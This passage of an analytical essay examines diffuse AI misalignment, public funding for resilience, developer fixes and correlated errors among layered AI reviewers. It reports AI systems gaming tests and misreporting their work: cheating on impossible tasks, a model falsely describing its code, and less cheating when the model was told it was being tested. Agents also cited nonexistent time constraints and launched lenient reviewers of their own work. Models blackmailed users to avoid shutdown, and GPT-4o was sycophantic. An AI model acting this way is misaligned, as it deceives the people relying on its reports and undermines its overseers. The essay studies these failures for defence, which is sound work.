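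In another way, diffuse misalignment is easier to defend against than misuse. Attackers look for the weakest point, so inspecting a random 5% of a company's defences may miss the one that matters. An agent with no plan does not save its bad work for the reports that nobody will inspect, so a company can estimate how often it fails from a random sample. If thorough checks of 200 randomly chosen reports find that 20 are false, the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%, and the company can decide which jobs to take away from the agent. But this works only if the checks find the faults.

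A related argument favours defences that don't depend on accurate forecasts. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) make it in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guide written with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The usual way to assess a risk is to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For many AI risks, policymakers can't estimate either with confidence, and conclusive evidence may come too late. The guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt.

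Only part of this reasoning applies to diffuse misalignment. Minor misbehaviour is common enough to count, but the harm it does to users is much harder to estimate. That uncertainty is a good reason to limit how far an error can spread, but it doesn't justify neglecting the models, because reducing the rate of misbehaviour helps however harmful each incident is.

### Who has a reason to pay?

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. For example, suppose a shared database of AI failures would cost $10 million and save each of 100 firms $500,000. Together the firms would save $50 million, but no firm would spend $10 million to save $500,000, and each would prefer the others to pay.

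Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to resilience. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has used it to explain some of its health grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that many large companies can spend heavily on their own computer security, while organisations with fewer resources will struggle to put new defences in place quickly enough. Those organisations lack money rather than an incentive, but a subsidy could help with either problem.

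But much resilience mainly benefits whoever invests in it, so it is not a public good. A company that tests an agent's code before using it gets most of the benefit itself. Jackson's argument depends on this, because it treats resilience as a competitive advantage and holds that the long-run winner is whoever accumulates the most benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents. That harm can be significant even if no single accident is a national catastrophe.

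In a hypothetical example, one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents. Its rival starts two years later and gains the same amount each year, but loses only 20. The early starter is 120 ahead when its rival begins. The rival then closes the gap by 20 a year and draws level after six years.

If Jackson is right, firms and countries have selfish reasons to invest in resilience, which weakens the fifth premise. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different defences. Firms will pay for checks on their own AI, at least once they notice the losses. Public money is most useful for protecting other people from firms' failures and for reporting those failures so that others can learn from them, because firms have less reason to do either.

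Some work on fixing models is also a public good. If one developer publishes a better way to grade hard tasks, every other developer can use it for free. The public-good argument therefore supports shared research on fixing models as well as on resilience.

Commercial incentives also don't push developers to fix everything. Customers complain about an agent that stops halfway through a task, but they are less likely to complain about one that hides a gap well, because they may never find it. Training models on what pleases customers could even make them hide gaps more. Greenblatt's forecasts fit this pattern, since he was more confident that developers would fix early stopping than that they would fix overselling. So the fifth premise is strongest for a comparison between visible faults in models and defences that many people share, and weak for one between hidden faults and checks that a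 company would pay for anyway.

### Where the OpenAI Foundation's money goes

The largest pledge that mentions AI resilience comes with few details. By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience together, but had not said how quickly it would spend the money (Associated Press, in Newsday). In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, including AI resilience.

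In mid-2026, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, which is about 0.5% of the $25 billion and roughly 13% of the minimum that Taylor announced for the year.

Later figures mostly concern other programmes or the Foundation as a whole. In September the Foundation announced more than $125 million for health data, under the life sciences part of its pledge. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which put its total 2025 grants at about $41 million. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Neither report breaks its total down by programme. At the start of October, the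 OpenAI Foundation website still linked to Zaremba's essay as its latest news on resilience.

Some of this funding pays for work on the models themselves. The resilience programme has four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety". The last covers whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend, and it includes alignment research. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. Zaremba still calls that work critical, but now considers it only one part of what society needs.

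The biological and cyber grants are mainly for protection against attackers. None of the four areas is specifically about catching bad AI work in ordinary jobs. The closest is a plan for public infrastructure to verify that models are safe in use, which Zaremba lists under model safety. A large resilience budget therefore may not pay for helping society notice when an AI oversells its code or skips checks.

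OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026, also commits $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. This counts against the idea that private companies will not fund resilience. But the sum includes subsidised access to OpenAI's own models, so it isn't directly comparable with a cash grant, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in getting more organisations to use those models.

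### Untested defences and slow governments

Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. This could be a reason to spend more, since a neglected field may offer cheap early gains. For example, the first good database of AI failures is probably worth more than the tenth. But it could also be a reason for caution, because nobody can be confident that an untested defence will prevent anything. Developers can use their imperfect measures of misbehaviour to compare one model with the next, whereas an institution that adopts a new check often has no record of how many errors got through before.

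Official interest in societal resilience is growing. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) devoted a chapter to it, with sections on monitoring AI, responding to incidents and building infrastructure for AI agents. In September, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged countries to "harden and build defenses", according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026).

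Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' policy response on resilience so far "underwhelming". In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on measures supported by both sides of the debate, such as transparency and audits. They say this is because resilience needs many decision-makers to work together. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get information quickly to the hospitals, schools and small businesses that need it. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, since the president can do it without Congress.

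They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would help with many problems besides AI. That may be right as a long-term goal, but it means an extra dollar spent on resilience can be expected to achieve less if the measure depends on government. A developer can change how it grades hard tasks without anyone else's agreement, whereas a national system for reporting AI failures might need a new law, a budget and thousands of organisations willing to admit their mistakes.

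## How much can developers fix at the source?

A change to a model reaches everyone who uses it, while organisations have to build outside checks one by one. This is an argument for fixing models first, and it gets stronger as more organisations use the same model.

Suppose 10,000 companies each give the same agent 1,000 tasks a year, and it misreports 10% of them, producing a million bad reports. If the developer spends $10 million on better grading and halves the rate, it prevents 500,000 of them. The companies could get the same result if each spent $5,000 on a check that caught half of its bad reports, at a total cost of $50 million. With ten times as many companies, the checks would cost $500 million, while the better grading would still cost $10 million.

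In practice the gap is narrower. One firm can sell the same testing tool to thousands of others, though each buyer still has to fit it to its own work. A check may also remain useful across several models, while a developer may have to repeat its fix for each new one. The fix also doesn't help people who use other developers' models, or open-weight copies that nobody updates. But where a fix is available, it will often be cheaper.

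Leverage also works in the other direction, because a bad change reaches everyone too.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

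OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

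OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the tests it did run missed the problem. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction. It later called that the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the old version was back for all free users and that paying users would follow (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back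 GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). The first repair took less than four days and the full reversal about five. Thousands of separate organisations would be unlikely to react as fast.

People outside OpenAI helped draw attention to the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called it a big story and had already heard from several journalists. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, but doesn't say how much public complaints sped up its decision. The update had passed OpenAI's own tests, so the decisive evidence came from real use.

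Users therefore helped cause the fault and helped discover it. A thumbs-up records that one reply pleased one person, but someone who sees many replies can notice that the model praises everything. OpenAI fixed the model, but the fix depended on users noticing the fault, which is a point in favour of resilience.

This case was unusually easy to fix because the fault was obvious to ordinary users and OpenAI had a better version to go back to. An agent that oversells its work may be harder to fix, since its users may not notice and earlier versions probably oversold their work too. Restoring the old model also did nothing about advice that people had already taken.

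OpenAI tried to fix its process as well as its model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### How far have repairs got?

Greenblatt's attempts to stop Opus 4.5 from abandoning tasks early give some idea of how hard a fault can be to fix. As a user, he could not retrain the model, so he changed its instructions and added automatic checks, according to Redwood Research.

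Greenblatt began by telling the agent to be thorough and to resist its tendency to stop early, but it often ignored this. He then required it to go through a checklist before finishing and to have a second agent review the work. When the reviewer found something missing, the first agent sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist, so he removed anything that hinted at hurry. He also found that agents used a spending limit as an excuse to stop, so he thought it best to set limits higher than he wanted. Finally, he added a planning agent that split the work into smaller tasks and reassigned any missing parts.

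Where the problems were worst, measures of this kind fixed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. They also made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without the checklist, though, the agent still skipped parts of the job.

Measures that cut misreporting by 80% would lower a 10% rate to 2%, enough to offset a fivefold increase in use. A developer could build such measures into its product for every customer, and might do better by retraining the model. But Greenblatt tailored his measures to specific faults, and he thinks a general version would have worked less well.

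Developers' own results also show partial progress. One common test gives a model a task with no honest solution and records whether it cheats instead of admitting defeat. Greenblatt cites a rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026, even when the instructions clearly forbade cheating. He found this somewhat alarming, because he assumed Anthropic was trying to reduce it, and he described it as similar to earlier models. The figures in *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, are more encouraging:

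| Impossible task | Model | Cheating without a warning | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

When the models were told not to cheat, the cheating rate on coding tasks fell by almost half from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The warning reduced Mythos Preview's cheating on both coding and computer tasks, whereas Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when warned. But Mythos Preview still broke the explicit rule in one in five impossible coding tasks, so it is far from fixed.

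Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. Two days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported results from a different benchmark with planted opportunities to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

That looked like a major improvement until peralice read the attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Fable had described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code slightly, but enough to change what the solution did. The descriptions sounded honest, so the grader had at first seemed to be wrong.

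peralice then took one task on which Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 cheated as well. peralice's tentative view, after a couple of days' work, is that it lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 but is much better at avoiding obvious traps.

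Anthropic's own audit also suggests that being tested affects how its newest models behave. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge rated whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes behaviour. If it mostly makes the model more careful, the measured improvement overstates the real one.

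### Why fixes favour faults that are easy to measure

To train a fault out of a model, a developer has to recognise it in many attempts, score those attempts lower, and confirm that the next model does better. Each step requires a way to measure the fault.

Suppose an agent leaves something important out of 20% of its reports, and the grader notices half of these omissions, so the measured rate is 10%. Training that penalises the omissions the grader notices might bring the measured rate close to zero, while the true rate falls only to about 10%. If the agent learns to hide half of the omissions the grader used to notice, instead of avoiding them, the true rate falls only to about 15%, and the developer still measures a rate close to zero.

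Anthropic has sharply reduced dishonest code summaries, which are relatively easy to catch because a grader can compare a summary with the code. Research plans are harder to judge. Anthropic reports that when teams used Mythos 5.2 for demanding scientific planning, it showed, like earlier models, "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new an idea was (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Some of these failures probably reflect a lack of skill rather than misalignment, but whatever the cause, a developer would struggle to train them away because it takes an expert to notice them.

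Greenblatt adds that a fixed test becomes less informative as models improve. A new model may look honest on last year's hard tasks because those tasks have become easy for it.

### What commercial pressure leaves out

Sloppy agents annoy customers and slow down developers' own research, which relies more and more on AI, so developers have reason to fix them. But Greenblatt is sceptical, though unsure, that commercial pressure alone will fix faults that are hard to notice and measure.

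Greenblatt's argument depends on how companies fix the problem. They might collect better training data for the tasks they care about most, many of which are fairly easy to check, or improve supervision of tasks where human judges mostly agree. Either approach could produce an excellent coding agent without much improving work on which experts disagree. A general method for making good behavior carry over to unfamiliar work would help far more. Greenblatt thinks such a method might mostly solve the problem if the models were not scheming, but companies can succeed commercially without finding one.

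Developers can win business by fixing faults that customers can measure. A bank can count how often each coding agent's software breaks and choose the better agent, but a government that asks an AI for a 20-year pension plan may not learn for decades whether the advice was good. A developer whose model gives better pension advice may therefore lose the contract to a rival whose model writes more persuasive plans. Bad publicity can correct this only when the public can see the fault, as it could with GPT-4o.

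Companies might train models on customers' real tasks so that the training matches the work. This fix is commercially attractive, but it could make misalignment worse. Greenblatt warns that it could reward models for misbehaviour that nobody catches and teach them to care about how their work looks over longer periods. Training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings was a mild version of this problem.

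He concludes that safety researchers should focus on the tasks that are hardest to check, because companies would probably fix ordinary software faults anyway. He also favours pressing companies to shift some effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

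In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

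This is an uncomfortable basis for reassurance, because developers are working harder to increase capabilities than to do anything else. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capability among the limits of its analysis. The company's language has also become less confident. In 2025 it described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

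The 2026 review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same. The review also concerns catastrophe, not everyday misbehaviour. Limited capability protects much less against everyday misbehaviour, since an agent needs very little skill to skip a test and not mention it.

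### Can developers keep learning from failures?

Optimists about alignment answer that developers don't have to get everything right the first time, because they can learn from failures, as engineers do from bridge collapses and OpenAI did from its problems with GPT-4o. Well-behaved models can also help people supervise their successors, which are usually only somewhat more capable. If this is right, diffuse misalignment is a fairly manageable problem, because the failures are frequent enough to study and most are small enough to survive.

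The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies would blackmail a user in some experiments to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Finding new faults is part of learning, but it also means work on the old ones had not prevented others.

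Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepts much of the optimistic case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, a judgment Greenblatt disputes. He also expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away easily detected faults. When a person can tell from a record of a model's actions whether it did something wrong, developers have a reliable answer to train towards and can keep trying until the fault is gone.

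Hubinger worries about what happens when that answer is no longer available. A system more capable than its overseers may do things too complex for them to follow, with flaws too subtle for them to catch. A model may also behave well for the wrong reasons in cases people can check, and so behave badly in cases they can't. Hubinger is most concerned about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because it rewards models for acquiring resources and influence. He thought developers had barely begun such training. In September 2026, he put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

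Hubinger wrote in 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly. This is true of many of the failures Greenblatt describes, since a record shows whether an agent ran a test. It is less true when experts can follow every step of the work and still disagree about whether the result is good. For that kind of work, part of the problem Hubinger expects in the future already exists.

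Models are also moving further into work that few people can judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, but most research can't be checked this way. Developers that want to train models to do such research honestly will increasingly have to rely on other AI systems to grade the results.

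## When do several layers of checking fail together?

An organisation that doesn't trust one check on a coding agent's work can add others, such as review by a second AI, automatic tests, and review by an employee. A few checks will catch nearly everything if they fail independently. But if they tend to miss the same errors, adding another like them helps little, and the money may be better spent on improving the model or on a different kind of check.

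Expected harm from AI errors is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = tasks × error rate × share missed × harm per missed error.

Harm is proportional to the error rate multiplied by the share missed, which is the fraction of errors that get past every check. Halving either one therefore prevents the same amount of harm, so the choice between them depends on the resources each would take.

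### A shared blind spot

If each check misses a fraction m of errors, independently of the others, then k checks together miss a fraction m^k. Three independent checks that each miss 20% would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

Now suppose a fraction s of errors escapes every check. For example, the agent, the AI reviewer and the author of the tests might all misunderstand what the customer wanted in the same way. If the checks work independently on the remaining errors, then

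share missed = s + (1 − s)m^k.

Suppose a million tasks have a 1% error rate, which gives 10,000 errors, and three checks each miss 20% of the errors outside the blind spot. If no errors are in the blind spot (s = 0), 80 escape. If 10% are (s = 0.1), 1,072 escape, including 1,000 from the blind spot. The table shows how many errors escape after various improvements.

| Improvement | Errors that escape if s = 0 | Errors that escape if s = 0.1 |
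|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,072 |
| Add a fourth similar check | 16 | 1,014 |
| Halve what each of the three checks misses outside the blind spot | 10 | 1,009 |
| Halve the model's error rate | 40 | 536 |
| Halve s | (no blind spot) | 576 |

Without a blind spot (s = 0), adding a fourth check prevents more errors than halving the model's error rate. Halving the error rate prevents more once s is above about 0.5%, and far more when s is 10%.

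A check without the shared blind spot can help even if it isn't very good. Suppose the fourth check misses half of all errors, both inside and outside the blind spot. It would be much weaker than the existing checks if used alone, but adding it to them leaves 536 errors, compared with 1,014 if the fourth check is of the same kind as the others.

A company could easily overlook the blind spot if it tested its checks one at a time. In this example, each check misses the 10% of errors in the blind spot and a fifth of the other 90%, or 28% in total. If the company assumed the checks were independent, it would multiply the three 28% miss rates together and expect about 220 errors to escape, roughly a fifth of the true number. To measure the blind spot, it would have to find errors another way, such as through customer complaints, and count how many had passed all three checks.

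### What each improvement costs

With s = 0.1, the fourth similar check prevents about 58 errors, while halving the model's error rate prevents 536. Halving the error rate is therefore better value unless it costs more than nine times as much as the check. Halving s prevents 496 errors, so it is also better value than the check unless it costs more than about eight and a half times as much.

Checks cost money on every task, unlike model fixes. At $1 a task, the fourth check would cost $1 million, or about $17,000 for each of the 58 extra errors it catches. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good work, someone has to look into 9,900 false alarms to find those errors.

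The comparison also assumes that the model fix removes errors inside and outside the blind spot equally. If the fix instead halved the error rate by removing only errors outside the blind spot, all 1,000 errors inside it would remain, and a total of 1,032 errors would still escape, hardly fewer than before. This is a real risk because developers can most easily train away the faults they can detect. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that AI progress has a similar effect, removing errors unique to one system faster than errors that systems share.

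### Running the same model again

The simplest extra check is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time, at random. The majority of three runs is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Running a model two extra times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4% if the errors on each run are independent. But if the model gets the same 20% of questions wrong on every run, the error rate stays at 20%.

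Real models fall between these extremes, and on some tasks they are close to the worse one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of one model trade forecasts on 50 questions. Their errors were so similar that the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%).

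Using different models helps, but perhaps not much. In the same experiments, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging 15 models would have reduced the overall bias almost fourfold, but on two sets of questions averaging barely reduced it.

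### How often do AI systems share mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

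AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the models they check. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. The researchers also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. Every judge favoured models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model. The Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions,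 with 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of AI judges loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6.

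All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A typical judge was wrong on about 325 items, so if one judge had done the work and the other eight had checked it by answering the same questions, up to 16% of its errors would have passed every check. That is a rough real-world counterpart to s, and it is higher than the 0.1 in the illustration. It may be too high for ordinary work, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

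Other studies also found that shared errors are common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a legal test. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

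A majority vote can make checking worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studied eight AI judges of mathematical answers and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of them. If an answer fools most judges, consulting more of them makes a majority for it more likely. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine such calls accepted 53.4%. A company could instead reject any work that a single judge objects to, as the layered model above assumes, but it would then have more false alarms.

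### Are the shared mistakes just hard questions?

Two students who both fail the hardest exam questions will share many mistakes even if neither copied. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the evidence that AI models make correlated errors. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed two collections of test results and allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

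But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if nearly every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models appeared to have little in common beyond the difficulty of the questions. The correlation emerged only when the researchers added other companies' models. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

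Kohli's study partly avoids this circularity because it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% when difficulty was divided into finer categories. This result isn't conclusive either, since questions that are hard for a model may be easy for people.

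Reviewers may all miss the same error because it is hard to spot or because they were trained similarly. The error gets through either way, but the company's choice of remedy depends on the cause. A more capable reviewer may catch errors that are hard to spot, while errors missed because of similar training call for a reviewer that works differently.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of research and coding work, which is closer to what agents do at work than multiple-choice questions are. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. However, the errors include false alarms. GPT-5.4 was strict about code, often treating optional conditions as requirements. A strict checker and a lenient one will have few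 errors in common, so we can infer little from a low overlap about how much bad work would get past both.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested more directly whether a second review should come from a different model, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. The study is small, and it used planted errors. A model might find its own natural mistakes harder to notice.

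### When the work misleads its reviewers

So far s has been a fixed property of the checks. Greenblatt's experience suggests that the agent doing the work can increase s, because several reviewers may all read the same misleading report.

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that AI reviewers described fairly straightforward work reasonably well when he told them not to trust existing descriptions. On harder projects, reviewers who noticed cheating often still understated it and overstated what the agent had achieved. They were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them what kind to look for. Agents sometimes launched their own reviewers with instructions that made the reviews more lenient. Greenblatt blames both gullible reviewers and agents that exaggerate.

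Greenblatt also found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This makes it risky to produce several attempts and keep the one a reviewer rates highest. Suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of containing a cheat that the reviewer rates above any honest work. Then the top-rated of ten attempts will contain a cheat 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Greenblatt's impression is that he saw more cheating when he used methods like this.

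Regular reviews may have a similar effect. Reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately if the agents had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on next. Greenblatt guesses that the work had become adapted to one kind of review, which also helped it get past a somewhat different kind. If so, each extra round of AI review could catch some errors while making the remaining ones harder to find. The size of this effect is unknown.

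One remedy is to show the reviewer only the finished work. Song compared reviews in the conversation that had produced the work with reviews in a fresh session. The fresh session raised the score, which combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, only from 27.1% to 28.6%, not a significant difference. But this was a weak test of the remedy, because someone else had planted the errors and the agent had no reason to write a misleading defence of them.

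### Checks with different blind spots

Defenders of outside checks can reply that society doesn't have to rely on AI reviewers. An automatic test's result depends only on what the program does, however persuasive the agent's report is. People have different experience from language models, and customers notice whether a product works.

There is some evidence that layers of checking are less likely to fail together when they use different methods. *Theoria* (2026) compared two AI judges that assess a solution as a whole with a method that examines it as a series of small rewrites. All three were about equally precise. At least one of them went wrong on 15 problems, but all three went wrong on only two of those. The sample is small, but the overlap is much lower than one would expect from three versions of the same judge.

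Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster judges for scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, unclear scoring rules, and disagreement among the human raters whose scores were treated as correct.

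Tests also aren't independent if the agent writes them. Greenblatt found that agents preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing, and were reluctant to try out the whole program even when he asked. Tests written by someone else are safer but still incomplete, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stronger models more often pass fixed tests with faulty work.

Kohli estimated that panels of people contain between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their reading counted as correct. People may also lose some of that independence if they read the agent's report first.

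So before adding a check, a company should ask what information the new check would use that the existing ones don't. A third AI reviewer that reads the same report adds little. A record of the commands the agent ran, or a trial with a few customers, is more likely to expose an error that every reader of the report has missed.

### Preventing losses and limiting them

The last quantity in the formula is the harm from each missed error. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Fixing a model and catching an error before anyone relies on it are both self-protection. Keeping backups so that a company can undo an agent's changes is self-insurance. Societal resilience therefore includes both self-protection and self-insurance.

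In the formula, model fixes and backups are substitutes, so more of either reduces the value of the other. If each of the 1,072 missed errors costs $1,000, halving the model's error rate saves $536,000. If backups first cut the cost of each error to $500, the same model fix saves only $268,000.

The relationship can change when people buy market insurance. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarises Ehrlich and Becker's result that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but can complement self-protection, so that having one makes the other more worthwhile. A fully insured company has little reason to prevent errors if it pays the same premium whatever it does. If the insurer charges less when an agent has a lower error rate, the company has a reason to choose a better agent.

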